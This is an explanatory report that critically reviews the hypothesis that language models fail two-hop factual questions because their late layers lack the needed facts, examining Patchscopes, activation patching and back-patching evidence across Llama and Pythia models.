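# Do language models fail two-step factual questions because their late layers lack the facts?

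## What does it mean for a model to know two facts and fail to combine them?

Anyone who knows that John Lennon performed *Imagine* and that Yoko Ono was his wife can finish the sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". This is called a two-hop question because answering it requires chaining two facts. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often complete each fact correctly on its own but get the two-hop question wrong when they have to answer immediately. Combining facts inside the network, without writing out intermediate steps, is called latent reasoning.

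A language model processes text in a sequence of layers. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the order of those layers explains many of the failures. According to the paper, the model sometimes works out "John Lennon" so late that the remaining layers do not contain the fact about his wife. This report calls that explanation the missing-knowledge hypothesis.

*Imagine* is the source entity (e1), John Lennon is the bridge entity (e2), whom the question never names, and Yoko Ono is the target entity (e3). The first relation (r1), "performer", links the source to the bridge, and the second (r2), "spouse", links the bridge to the target.

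### From the question to the answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which first split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). If we treat each word as one token for simplicity, the question "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" has eight tokens. The two that matter most are t1, "Imagine", which ends the description of the bridge entity, and t2, "is", which ends the whole question.

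Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on little more than the token itself. The vector then passes through the model's layers, and each layer produces a new version of it, called the token's hidden state. Llama 3 8B, one of the models Biran and colleagues studied, has 32 layers, and Llama 3 70B has 80.

A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: for each token it computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, then adds in a weighted mix of what their states contain. The MLP sublayer (short for multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's state separately, using parameters fixed in training. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the whole update in one line:

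$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what attention adds and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what the MLP adds. Each layer adds to the state rather than replacing it. Information moves between tokens only through attention, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. "Imagine" can therefore receive information from "spouse" and "performer", but "performer" can't receive any from "Imagine".

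The model produces its answer at t2. After the last layer, it multiplies the state of "is" by a matrix that gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. If "Yoko" scores highest, the model gets the question right. Anything computed elsewhere in the network can affect the answer only if it has reached the state of "is" by the last layer.

Biran and colleagues describe a successful run roughly as follows. In the early layers, the state at "Imagine" comes to encode John Lennon. In the middle layers, attention carries that information to "is". In the later layers, the state at "is" changes from encoding Lennon to encoding Yoko Ono. Whether models usually work this way is disputed, and a model could in principle get from the song to Ono without representing Lennon. But the hypothesis only makes sense if we assume this process.

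### Why the order of the layers matters

Within one forward pass (one trip through the stack), information moves only to later layers, and only to the same token or later ones. Attention in layer 20, for example, works on the states that layer 19 produced. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), information travels at most L steps per pass in a model with L layers. A longer prompt adds computation within each layer but doesn't add layers.

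Layer 8's output can still be present in layer 20, because each layer adds to a running sum, but layer 20 can't rerun layer 8's computation. Suppose the weights in layer 8 turn "John Lennon" plus "spouse" into "Yoko Ono", and no later layer can do the same. If the model has identified Lennon by layer 6, layer 8 can look up his spouse. If Lennon appears only in layer 20, layer 8 has already run without him and will not run again, so the model can't use the fact to answer the question even though its weights contain it.

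The single-hop question "The spouse of John Lennon is" avoids this problem, since it contains the name from the start. The hypothesis is attractive because it explains how a model that stores the second fact only in its early layers can pass both one-fact tests and still fail the two-step question.

Despite this constraint, a model that identifies the bridge entity late can still answer a two-hop question if its late layers also hold the second fact and enough layers remain to use it. The one-way flow is a property of the architecture, but whether the late layers lack the facts is an empirical question.

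Written reasoning removes this limit. Suppose the model first writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon". Each token it writes re-enters at the first layer as new input, so the name now passes through every layer, including layer 8. *Turbo Connection* (2026) describes chain of thought, the usual term for such written steps, as a way of passing information from higher layers to lower ones. Each token can carry very little information, at most log₂|V| bits according to *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. That is about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. This is enough for a two-hop question, because the second hop needs only the name of the bridge entity, which takes a few tokens.

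The limit thus applies to the computation between one written token and the next. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) uses the term "opaque serial depth" for the most steps a model can take in sequence before it has to produce something a person could read. To answer a two-hop question directly, the model has to do both lookups, in the right order, within those steps.

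### What counts as a failure

A model fails to combine two facts when it answers a question about each one correctly but gets the two-step question wrong. For example, it completes "The performer of Imagine is" with John Lennon and "The spouse of John Lennon is" with Yoko Ono, but completes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with something else. If it gets either single fact wrong, a simpler explanation for the wrong two-step answer is that it doesn't know that fact.

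Models often fail a two-hop question because they don't know one of the single facts. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorted questions by whether the model got the combined question right, failed only that one, or also missed at least one of the single facts. GPT-J, from 2021, failed 860 of the 1,093 two-hop questions in these three groups, but it had also missed at least one single fact in 562 of those, which leaves 298 failures of combination. For Llama 3 8B, from 2024, the same sorting leaves 420 out of 721.

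Press and colleagues (2023) named this failure the compositionality gap when they tested the GPT-3 family on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measure it as the share of combined questions a model gets wrong among those where it answers each step correctly on its own. The counts from Liu and colleagues work out to 56% for GPT-J and 41% for Llama 3 8B.

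Small models released since then still show the gap. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a test of two 2025 models, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-1B, on 20 handwritten chains. Both models answered every single-hop question correctly, but on the first wording of the combined questions they got 12 and 11 out of 20 right. A typical mistake was to stop at the bridge entity and answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

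Letting a model write out intermediate steps helps. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a gap of 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of about the same generation that writes out such steps. They are cautious about the cause because OpenAI has not published how o4-mini works, and it may differ from GPT-4o in other ways. The gap shrank less with DeepSeek's models, from 41% to 31%.

"Knowing" a fact here means only that the model produced the right completion, perhaps once. *Composition Collapse* (2026) objects that a model can answer a single-hop question correctly without reliable access to the fact, and then lose it in a longer chain. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from unreliable recall rather than failed composition. Asking each single-hop question in several wordings would reduce the problem, but it would also leave fewer failures to study.

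A model can also answer correctly without combining the two facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of an unfinished sentence about where the Summer Olympics took place in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, ending in "the country of". The model is meant to link Johansson to 1984, and the 1984 Olympics to the United States. But her name may have appeared alongside "United States" many times in the training data, or the model may guess the United States because it often follows "the country of". Both are shortcuts because they produce the right answer without using the bridge entity, 1984.

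Researchers have to remove such questions before they measure anything. If the shortcuts stay in, the gap looks smaller than it is. Worse, when researchers compare successful runs with failed ones to find where the failures go wrong, some of the successes will be runs in which the model never did two hops.

The filters differ in strictness. Biran and colleagues delete part of each question and drop those the model still answers correctly. For example, they drop a question if the model outputs "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". Yang and colleagues search about 4.8 billion documents and keep only questions whose source and target entities never appear together in any of them. They write that Biran and colleagues overlooked associations between source and target. That criticism seems too harsh, because the "spouse of Imagine" filter is meant to catch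 such associations. Still, a model's response to an incomplete question is weaker evidence than a search of the text it might have learned from.

### Four tools for looking inside a run

To find where a model went wrong, researchers have to examine or change its hidden states, because they can't tell from the wrong answer alone. Four methods for doing this are common.

The logit lens takes a hidden state from an intermediate layer, say layer 15, and multiplies it by the matrix that the model normally uses after its last layer, to show which tokens score highest. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used a version of this on "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They took the state at the end of the song title, measured the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder", and checked whether it was higher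 than in the same sentence about "Thriller". The method takes little compute, but it reads out only single tokens and works poorly in early layers, where the states are often not yet in a form suited to the final matrix.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method of the same name, which gets a model to put a hidden state into words. Biran and colleagues took the state at "Imagine" after a given layer and inserted it into a different prompt, which lists names with short descriptions (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio, Samsung) and ends in a placeholder, "x". The inserted state replaces the placeholder's state, and the model continues the text. If it writes "John Lennon", they count the bridge entity as encoded at that layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied the method to the last token of "Alexander the Great", which comes out as Great Britain in the earliest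 layers, then as the Great Depression, and only later as Alexander. They also warn that the layers after the insertion keep computing and can add information that the state did not hold.

Activation patching swaps a hidden state during a run to see whether the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves its internal states, then runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one state with its saved counterpart. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that state carries information about which landmark it is. Putting a state from a working run into a broken one tests whether the state is *sufficient* to restore the right answer, while the reverse swap tests whether the original state was *necessary*. A component can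 pass one test and fail the other. For example, if the right answer depends on two components together, damaging either one is enough to lose it, but repairing only one doesn't restore it.

Attention knockout blocks information from passing directly between two tokens by setting the attention score between them to minus infinity in a chosen band of layers. The experimenter then checks how the output changes. Geva and colleagues did this in GPT-2 and GPT-J with single facts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Blocking attention from the last token to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. In a two-hop question, the corresponding cut is between t1 ("Imagine") and t2 ("is"). If the cut changes the answer, the model was using information that passed between those tokens in those layers.

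### Readable is not the same as used

The logit lens and Patchscopes show that an outside observer can extract "John Lennon" from a hidden state, a property researchers call decodability. They don't establish causal use, which means that the rest of the network uses that information. Establishing causal use requires an intervention such as patching or knockout.

Information that can be decoded from a model can have little effect on its output. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. They could decode how deeply nested each position was, which the task seems to require, but deleting the directions that encoded depth had almost no effect on performance. Blocking attention to the one matching bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage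 points on their harder test sets, compared with 1.4 for a randomly chosen connection. These models had two layers and one attention head each, and further tests suggested that the attention step does use some of the decodable information, so the result is less clear-cut than those figures alone suggest. It is still a good reason not to treat successful decoding as an explanation of how a model performs a task.

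When a model fails a two-hop question, decoding John Lennon at "Imagine" does not show that the second hop received this information. The tool may also fail to decode him when he is present. A hypothesis about facts arriving "too late" depends heavily on estimates of the layer where the bridge entity forms, and these are unreliable too. An insensitive tool will detect the entity at a later layer than the one where it formed, and Patchscopes can detect it too early if the layers after the insertion finish resolving it.

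### Three ways to lose a fact in the late layers

Suppose a run fails even though John Lennon reached the late layers at "is". People say that the knowledge was lost there, which can mean three different things.

The late layers may lack the fact. In that case, none of their weights map Lennon and "spouse" to Yoko Ono, so even inserting a perfect representation of Lennon at layer 20 would not produce the answer. "Lost" is an odd word for this case, because weights do not change during a run and the late layers never had the fact.

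The late layers may store the fact but fail to retrieve it, because their weights produce "Yoko Ono" only from certain inputs, perhaps states like those that form when the words "John Lennon" appear in the text. A state built from "the performer of Imagine" may represent Lennon more weakly, fail to separate him from the song, or encode him in a form that those weights don't respond to. If so, a better state *at the same layer* would correct the answer.

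Or later layers may overwrite the answer. The second hop works and Yoko Ono appears in the state at "is", but further additions to that state then push another token, such as John Lennon, above Yoko Ono. In this case, the model has every fact it needs where it can use it.

Biran and colleagues meant that the late layers lack the fact. They write that these layers may "no longer encode the necessary knowledge", and they treat that knowledge as something in the layers' parameters. Less strictly, they also say that late layers sometimes "lack the needed functionality", which would cover an untriggered fact too, and they allow that a model may run out of layers. All of these produce the same wrong answer, so we need to ask whether their main experiment, back-patching (copying a late hidden state into an earlier layer and continuing the run), can distinguish a missing fact from one that was untriggered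 or overwritten.

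## Why would late layers lack the facts, and what does back-patching show?

Biran and colleagues looked inside six models to find where each hop happens. From the order of the hops, they concluded that late layers might lack some of the facts they need, and they used back-patching to check that conclusion. Their measurements support a two-step process in many of the questions that models get right. The measurements are much weaker evidence about why models get other questions wrong, and back-patching doesn't settle this either, partly because its criterion for success is so generous.

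### The questions and the models

The questions come from Wikidata, a public database of facts edited by volunteers. Biran and colleagues picked entities with many recorded facts to serve as bridges. For each bridge, they paired a fact that leads to it with one that leads on from it, then used handwritten templates to turn the pair into a phrase. This gave them 82,020 two-hop questions.

The experiments covered Llama 2 7B and 13B and Pythia 6.9B and 12B, all from 2023, and Llama 3 8B and 70B, from 2024, where "7B" means 7 billion parameters. The shortcut filters drop a question if the model still answers it correctly with the source entity or the first relation deleted. They removed between 10% and 14% of the questions, depending on the model.

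From the remaining questions, they sampled failures and successes for each model. In a failure, the model gets both single facts right but the combined question wrong. In a success, it gets the combined question and the first fact right. They took at most 50 failures and 100 successes for each type of bridge entity, which gave 202 to 595 failures and 172 to 656 successes per model. Because of these caps, we can't infer each model's failure rate from these counts.

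The successful and failed runs aren't quite comparable, because Biran and colleagues didn't check whether the model knew the second fact in the successful ones. In some of those, the model may have reached an answer such as "Yoko Ono" in a way that the filters missed, even though it can't name Lennon's wife when asked directly.

### From the order of the hops to missing facts

In the successful runs, Patchscopes found the bridge entity at t1 ("Imagine") in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. It first appeared there between layers 5 and 9 on average in the five smaller models, which have 32 to 40 layers, and at layer 27 of 80 in Llama 3 70B.

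Biran and colleagues used three tests to check whether this information then moves to t2 ("is"). They blocked attention from t2 to t1 in bands of seven layers to see whether the answer changed, projected each update to the state at t2 onto the vocabulary to see whether the bridge entity ranked first, and ran Patchscopes on t2. At least one test was positive in 78% to 97% of the successes, first around layers 10 to 15 in the smaller models and layer 29 in the largest.

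Patchscopes found the target entity at t2 in 71% to 86% of successes. On average, the target first appeared there four to nine layers after the bridge entity first appeared at t1, which is the main evidence that the second hop follows the first.

The averages don't fit the pathway perfectly. In the pathway, "is" (t2) encodes Lennon, the bridge, before Ono, the target. But in Llama 2 13B and both Llama 3 models, the target first appears at t2 in an earlier layer, on average, than the bridge does (30.7 against 35.2 in Llama 3 70B). Each average covers only the questions where Patchscopes found that entity, so this doesn't prove that any single run worked in the wrong order. Biran and colleagues also accept that other pathways probably exist, and they didn't trace how the relations, such as "spouse", enter the computation.

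They argue that both early and later layers must hold facts, because early layers resolve the first hop and later layers resolve the second. But layers differ in what they do, and a model has a limited number of them, so they conclude that the second hop will likely sometimes happen in layers that can't look up the fact it needs.

This makes it plausible that the late layers lack some facts, but Biran and colleagues don't explain why training would leave out any particular one. They also write that the information for the second hop seems to exist in the parameters of the middle and upper layers, because the target entity emerges there at t2. The hypothesis therefore has to be that the late layers hold some second-hop facts and lack others, and that most failures involve the missing ones.

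Later work has challenged the idea that facts are stored mainly in early layers. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) traced which parameters of Llama 2 7B contribute to an answer. They place the step that combines an entity with a relation in layers 20 to 31, near the top of the model, and conclude that their results only partly agree with "hopping too late".

### Do the failures run late?

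If the failures happen because the bridge entity appears too late, it should appear later in failed runs than in successful ones. The table lists the averages that Biran and colleagues report, first for successes and then for failures.

| Model | Layers | Failures tested | First layer with bridge at t1 | First layer with bridge at t2 | First sign of information passing from t1 to t2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
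| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 351 | 8.9 / 9.1 | 15.3 / 16.4 | 12.8 / 8.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 413 | 7.7 / 7.4 | 18.2 / 17.9 | 15.5 / 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 371 | 8.9 / 11.9 | 14.3 / 15.3 | 10.2 / 7.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 595 | 27.1 / 29.2 | 35.2 / 34.5 | 29.1 / 20.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 202 | 5.4 / 4.9 | 11.4 / 9.2 | 11.9 / 8.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 372 | 5.0 / 6.3 | 12.2 / 12.9 | 11.2 / 9.3 |

At t1, the bridge entity appears later in failures in four of the six models. The delay is clearest in Llama 3 8B, at three layers, but in Llama 2 7B it is only a fifth of a layer, which is too small to mean much. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge appears slightly earlier in failures. Biran and colleagues write that the first hop generally resolves at higher layers in failed runs, which somewhat overstates these results.

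The timing at t2 matters more because the second hop takes place there. In three of the six models, the bridge entity arrives about one layer later in failures than in successes. In the other three it arrives earlier, by more than two layers in Pythia 6.9B. These results show no general delay at t2, where one should appear.

These averages also leave out many runs, because they include only those where Patchscopes found the bridge entity at t2. In Llama 3 8B, that was only 25% of failures, compared with 37% of successes. In the other 75% of failures, information about the bridge entity may never have reached t2, or Patchscopes may have missed it, so the average doesn't show whether it arrived late in those runs.

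The last column seems to show a larger difference. In five of the six models, information first passes from t1 to t2 earlier in failures than in successes, and in Llama 3 70B it does so nine layers earlier. In that model's failures, it passes at layer 20 on average, but the bridge entity doesn't appear at t1 until layer 29. The order is the same in Llama 3 8B and, narrowly, in Llama 2 7B. If these figures are right, information moves from "Imagine" to "is" before the representation at "Imagine" encodes Lennon. That would also be a timing problem, but the second hop would fail because it lacked the bridge entity, whether or not the late layers held the facts it needed.

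The comparison isn't fair, though, because Biran and colleagues used different tests for the two groups. When they blocked attention in a successful run, they counted an effect only if the model stopped giving the right answer. A failed run had no right answer to begin with, so they counted any change in the generated text. Changing the text is easier than turning a right answer into a wrong one, and the table records the first layer where an effect appears. The failures could therefore show earlier layers even if information moved the same way in both groups.

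### The target entity often shows up in failed runs

Patchscopes found the target entity at t2 in many of the runs that ended in a wrong answer. The share was 33% in Llama 2 13B, 40% in Llama 3 8B, 47% in Llama 2 7B, 50% in Llama 3 70B, 52% in Pythia 12B and 65% in Pythia 6.9B.

This fits badly with the idea that the model couldn't retrieve the second fact. If the state at "is" contains "Yoko Ono", then some layer has already done the second hop, and the model lost the answer afterwards. The shares are 15 to 38 percentage points below those for successful runs, so a missing fact could still account for some of the failures, but it is an unlikely explanation for those where the state already contains the answer.

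The hypothesis could still be right, because the second hop may have happened during the Patchscopes test. The method inserts a state into another prompt and continues running the model, so the state goes through more layers. For example, a state from layer 20 might contain Lennon and the relation "spouse", but not Ono. If it is inserted at layer 3 of the new prompt, it passes through the early layers, which may hold the fact that the late layers lack. The model could then write "Yoko Ono" even though the original run never represented her. The model always has the knowledge to do this, because Biran and colleagues chose failures in which it answers the second fact correctly.

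*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to take this worry seriously. The paper tests Patchscopes and a related method on two models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B. It finds that the descriptions often reflect the reading model's own knowledge, and that a reading model with extra knowledge makes up answers that the state doesn't contain. With Llama 3.1, Patchscopes also did worse on average than giving the same model the original text and asking the question (38% against 64%).

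The number of attempts also matters, because a question counts if a single continuation matches the target. Biran and colleagues inserted each state into every layer of the new prompt and sampled three continuations per insertion. In a 32-layer model, that makes 96 continuations for each state and 3,072 for each token they examined. When Li and colleagues used Patchscopes to ask for an athlete's sport, it scored 73%, averaged over the first 15 source layers, if a correct answer from any insertion layer counted, but 22% with one source layer and one insertion layer. Liu and colleagues warn that text generated from early-layer states is noisy and can match the right entity by accident, and they filter their results for this reason. A common target such as "United States" must be especially easy to match by accident.

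Biran and colleagues acknowledge that methods for decoding hidden states are approximations, but argue that their findings hold because their experiments look for positive signals and so give lower bounds. The results are lower bounds only if the one possible error is missing an entity that is there. The experiments made thousands of attempts and didn't measure how often an unrelated state produces the same name, so the numbers could also be too high.

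For each of these 33% to 65% of failures, either the answer was already in the state or the test added it. Only the second possibility is consistent with the missing-knowledge hypothesis. We therefore can't read the range as the share of failures in which the model had found the answer, or treat these failures as clear cases of a missing fact.

### How back-patching works

Suppose a 32-layer model gets the *Imagine* question wrong. Biran and colleagues run the question once and save the state of "is" after, say, layer 20. Then they run the same question again. After layer 8, they replace the state of "is" with the saved one and let layers 9 to 32 run as normal. If the model now writes "Yoko Ono", the patch has worked.

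In this example, the source is layer 20 and the destination is layer 8. The researchers test pairs of layers in which the destination is lower than the source, and they repeat the procedure separately for "Imagine". Unlike some earlier repair methods, back-patching does not require the name of the bridge entity. It also leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

Early layers regularly resolve the first hop, so they must contain factual knowledge. If the model fails only because the layers after a late hidden state lack the right fact, then back-patching, which feeds that state into the early layers, should produce the answer.

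Early layers that can turn "the performer of Imagine" into Lennon can't necessarily turn "the spouse of Lennon" into Ono. The model can identify Lennon's spouse, but that alone doesn't show which layers supply the answer.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues had already tried to repair a model's answers to two-step questions by patching. They generated 1,104 questions and kept the 46 for which Vicuna 13B, a 2023 model, handled each step correctly on its own. Patching worked best when they inserted the state at layers 6 to 16. They explain that later layers didn't work because the model had already processed the second relation and copied the result to the last token by then. They don't attribute this to missing facts.

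### How many failures it repairs

At least one pair of layers produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of failures, depending on the model and the token. The table also gives the number of layer pairs in a model of each depth, and the share of failures that luck alone would fix if each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer.

| Model | Layer pairs | Repaired at t1 | Repaired at t2 | Expected by luck at 0.1% per pair |
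|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 496 | 41% | 42% | 39% |
| Llama 2 13B | 780 | 32% | 36% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 496 | 39% | 47% | 39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3,160 | 57% | 58% | 96% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 496 | 66% | 56% | 39% |
| Pythia 12B | 630 | 63% | 62% | 47% |

In Llama 3 8B, for example, a patch at t2 could repair about 175 of the 371 failures. Patching t2 repaired more failures than patching t1 in all four Llama models, though by less than one percentage point in the largest. Biran and colleagues therefore suggest that most failures may arise at the last token. But in both Pythia models, patching t1 repaired more failures.

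They also report that with back-patching, accuracy stays at 100% on the questions the model already got right. This means only that for each of these questions, at least one of the hundreds of patches left the answer intact. We should expect this, because copying a state back by a single layer will often change very little. The figure doesn't measure how many right answers a typical patch would destroy.

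For 64% of the failures in Llama 2 13B, no patch between any pair of layers at t2 corrected the answer. If the late layers in those runs contained a usable representation of Lennon, and the early layers held the fact about his wife, at least one of the 780 patches should have worked. The missing-facts hypothesis can explain these failures only with an added assumption, such as that early layers can't read a state in the form that late layers use. But if some layers can't read some states, that could also explain why the second hop fails in the late layers, even if those layers have the facts.

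### Where the successful patches lie

Biran and colleagues plot the successful patches on a grid of source and destination layers. The patterns at t1 and t2 are different.

At t1 ("Imagine") in Llama 2 13B, patches succeed more often when the source layer is low, and never when the destination layer is high. The successful patches therefore tend to move a state from an early layer to an even earlier one. Biran and colleagues think this gives the model a better chance at the first hop. That reading is sensible, but if it is right, these successes are little evidence of whether late layers hold the second fact. The model may only have needed to identify Lennon sooner or more clearly.

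At t2, the successful patches cluster where the source layer is late and the destination layer is early. The missing-knowledge hypothesis predicts this, since the patch moves the late state back to layers that may hold the fact. Biran and colleagues give that explanation, but they also say that the patch gives the model more time to resolve the second hop. If the model needed only more time, the same cluster would appear.

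The clusters show that the successes aren't scattered at random. But the percentages in these grids are shares of all successful patches, not of all failures, so a pair of layers can stand out on the grid and still repair only a few questions.

### One success in 496 tries

A failure counts as repaired if any pair of layers works. A model with L layers has L(L − 1)/2 pairs, which is 496 for 32 layers and 3,160 for 80. With that many attempts, even a very unlikely event becomes fairly likely. If each patch had a 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, and the patches were independent, the chance of at least one hit in 496 would be

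$$1-(1-0.001)^{496}\approx 0.39$$

This is close to the repair rates for Llama 2 7B and for t1 in Llama 3 8B. But it isn't a reliable estimate of how many repairs were luck, because the patches are far from independent. Each layer adds to a running sum, so the states after layers 20 and 21 are similar, and putting either into layer 8 will usually have a similar effect. If the 496 pairs behaved like 20 independent attempts, a 0.1% chance on each would give only a 2% chance of a repair by luck. Reaching 39% would require a chance of about 2.5% per attempt.

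The repair rates also don't follow the number of pairs. If every patch had the same small chance of working, deeper models should have much higher repair rates. But Llama 2 13B has a lower rate than Llama 2 7B despite having more pairs, and Pythia 6.9B has the highest rate with only 32 layers.

Luck could still explain many of the repairs. In some failures, the correct answer may have been such a close second that almost any disturbance to the state could put it ahead, though in others it was too far behind for a random disturbance to help. To find out how many repairs were due to luck, one would have to patch the same failed questions the same number of times with states that carry no relevant information. Biran and colleagues report no such control.

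It would also help to know how many patches work on each question. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) distinguishes "patch recoverability", the share of questions that at least one patch repairs, from "patch success density", the share of all patches that work on a given question. Biran and colleagues report only recoverability. A failure they count as repaired could have 200 working patches out of 496 or just one, and these would be very different kinds of evidence.

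"Hopping Too Late" says that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, because only some patches give the right answer and the user would have to pick the layers in advance. Written reasoning would probably improve answers far more, according to the paper. Its experiments cover only two-hop questions, but it predicts that longer chains involve similar mechanisms.

### What later experiments add

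In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on the same questions with two 2024 models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. They again found high success rates, so the basic result isn't limited to the original six models. But they explain it differently. They think back-patching helps by amplifying the bridge entity when it has reached t2 too weakly, and that copying the state from t1 to t2 usually works better for other failures.

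The closest thing to a control for luck comes from a different task. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) gave models text such as "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank", placed it among irrelevant sentences, and asked whether the bank was a geographical feature. The irrelevant sentences made models much less accurate. Lepori and colleagues then back-patched the state of "bank" in Gemma 2 9B, another 2024 model, searching separately for a working pair of layers for each pair of questions. Accuracy on ambiguous words rose by more than 30 percentage points.

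They then replaced the patches with random noise, trying 20 different disturbances at each layer they tested. This raised accuracy only slightly, which is evidence that back-patching does more than disturb the model until it happens to answer correctly. But the noise was only 1% or 5% of the size of each value in the state, and a state from a much later layer probably differs by far more. Their questions also have yes-or-no answers, so the result may not hold for tasks where the model has to produce a name.

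Lepori and colleagues also tested applying the same pair of layers to every question instead of searching for a pair separately for each one. Many pairs gave modest gains, but none reached 30 points, and patching late states into the earliest layers regularly made the model worse. They think different questions may need different pairs, which is plausible if the model resolves the relevant word at different depths. But we would see the same pattern if part of the gain from separate searches came from choosing each question's pair after seeing which pairs worked.

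Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, used a stricter rule, choosing the best layers for each task as a whole. They moved the states of image tokens from late layers to early ones in models that take both images and text. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. For questions about facts, such as which country a pictured landmark is in, the gains were only 0.3, 2.4 and 1.8 points in the three models. These gains aren't directly comparable with Biran and colleagues' repair rates, which cover only questions the model had got wrong, but they suggest that the effect of back-patching may look much smaller when the experimenter has to commit to one choice of layers.

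Whether a patch beats its controls also depends on where those controls can come from. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes patching experiments on models that fail to combine skills. At one fixed location per model, the patch beat the best control at the same position in 17 of 39 test conditions, but it beat the best control from any position or layer in only seven. Biran and colleagues searched hundreds of layer pairs per question, so a fair control would need an equally wide search.

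Most of their repairs probably still reflect something real about how the model works, rather than accident, but nobody has measured how many do. The evidence for this is the clusters of successful layers, the repetition by Yao and colleagues and the weak effect of noise in the "bank" task.

### What a successful patch could mean

Even a genuine repair doesn't show that the late layers lacked the fact, because the model may simply have needed more steps. In the example above, layers 9 to 20 process the state of "is" twice, so it goes through 44 layers instead of 32. The early layers may supply the missing fact on the second pass, as hypothesized. But the extra pass may instead strengthen a weak representation of Lennon, or of Ono if the state already included her. Or the state of "is", which now carries more information, may take in more from "Imagine" the second time. Liu and colleagues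 favour an explanation of this kind, in which back-patching restores recall of the later facts that was too weak in the early layers.

Biran and colleagues consider several of these explanations possible. Besides a shortage of layers, they mention that a model may pass information on before resolving it. They are less cautious in their abstract, where they present the repairs as evidence of what the later layers lack.

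Lepori and colleagues tried to separate the effect of extra computation from that of better timing. They inserted the late state of "bank" at the destination layer and kept it fixed at every layer up to the source, so the model couldn't process it further between them. The gains were about the same as with ordinary back-patching. In that task, then, making the finished state of "bank" available to the later words at earlier layers was enough.

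The same trick could work at t1 in a two-hop question, but it can't work at t2, because no later word reads from "is" before the model answers. If we held the state of "is" fixed from layer 8 to layer 20, it would leave layer 20 the same as in the original run, and the model would give the same wrong answer. So any repair at t2 must come from running some layers again. This makes t2 the better place to look for facts in the early layers, but it is also where it's hardest to tell a new fact from extra processing.

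Back-patching shows that a model can often reach the answer when it runs its earlier layers again, but it doesn't test the late layers. To show that the late layers couldn't have reached the answer, one would have to give them a clear representation of Lennon and the relation "spouse", at the depth where the second hop normally happens, and find that they still don't produce Ono.

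## Where does a language model store and read out its facts?

The missing-knowledge hypothesis assumes that a model stores most of its facts in early layers and fewer in later ones. Researchers have studied where facts are stored mainly with single-hop questions, by restoring damaged states, blocking attention and editing weights. Their results suggest that early and middle layers retrieve much of the model's information about an entity, and later layers then select the attribute needed to answer the question.

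### Tracing a fact to a layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses three runs of the same sentence. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers save every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model loses track of which landmark the sentence is about and will probably get the answer wrong. In the third run, they corrupt the name again but put back one clean state, such as the state of the last token of "Space Needle" after layer 15. The effect of that state is the probability it restores:

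$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

They traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, after layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only what the MLPs had added at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. As expected, restoring some states in the last layers at the end of the sentence also had strong effects.

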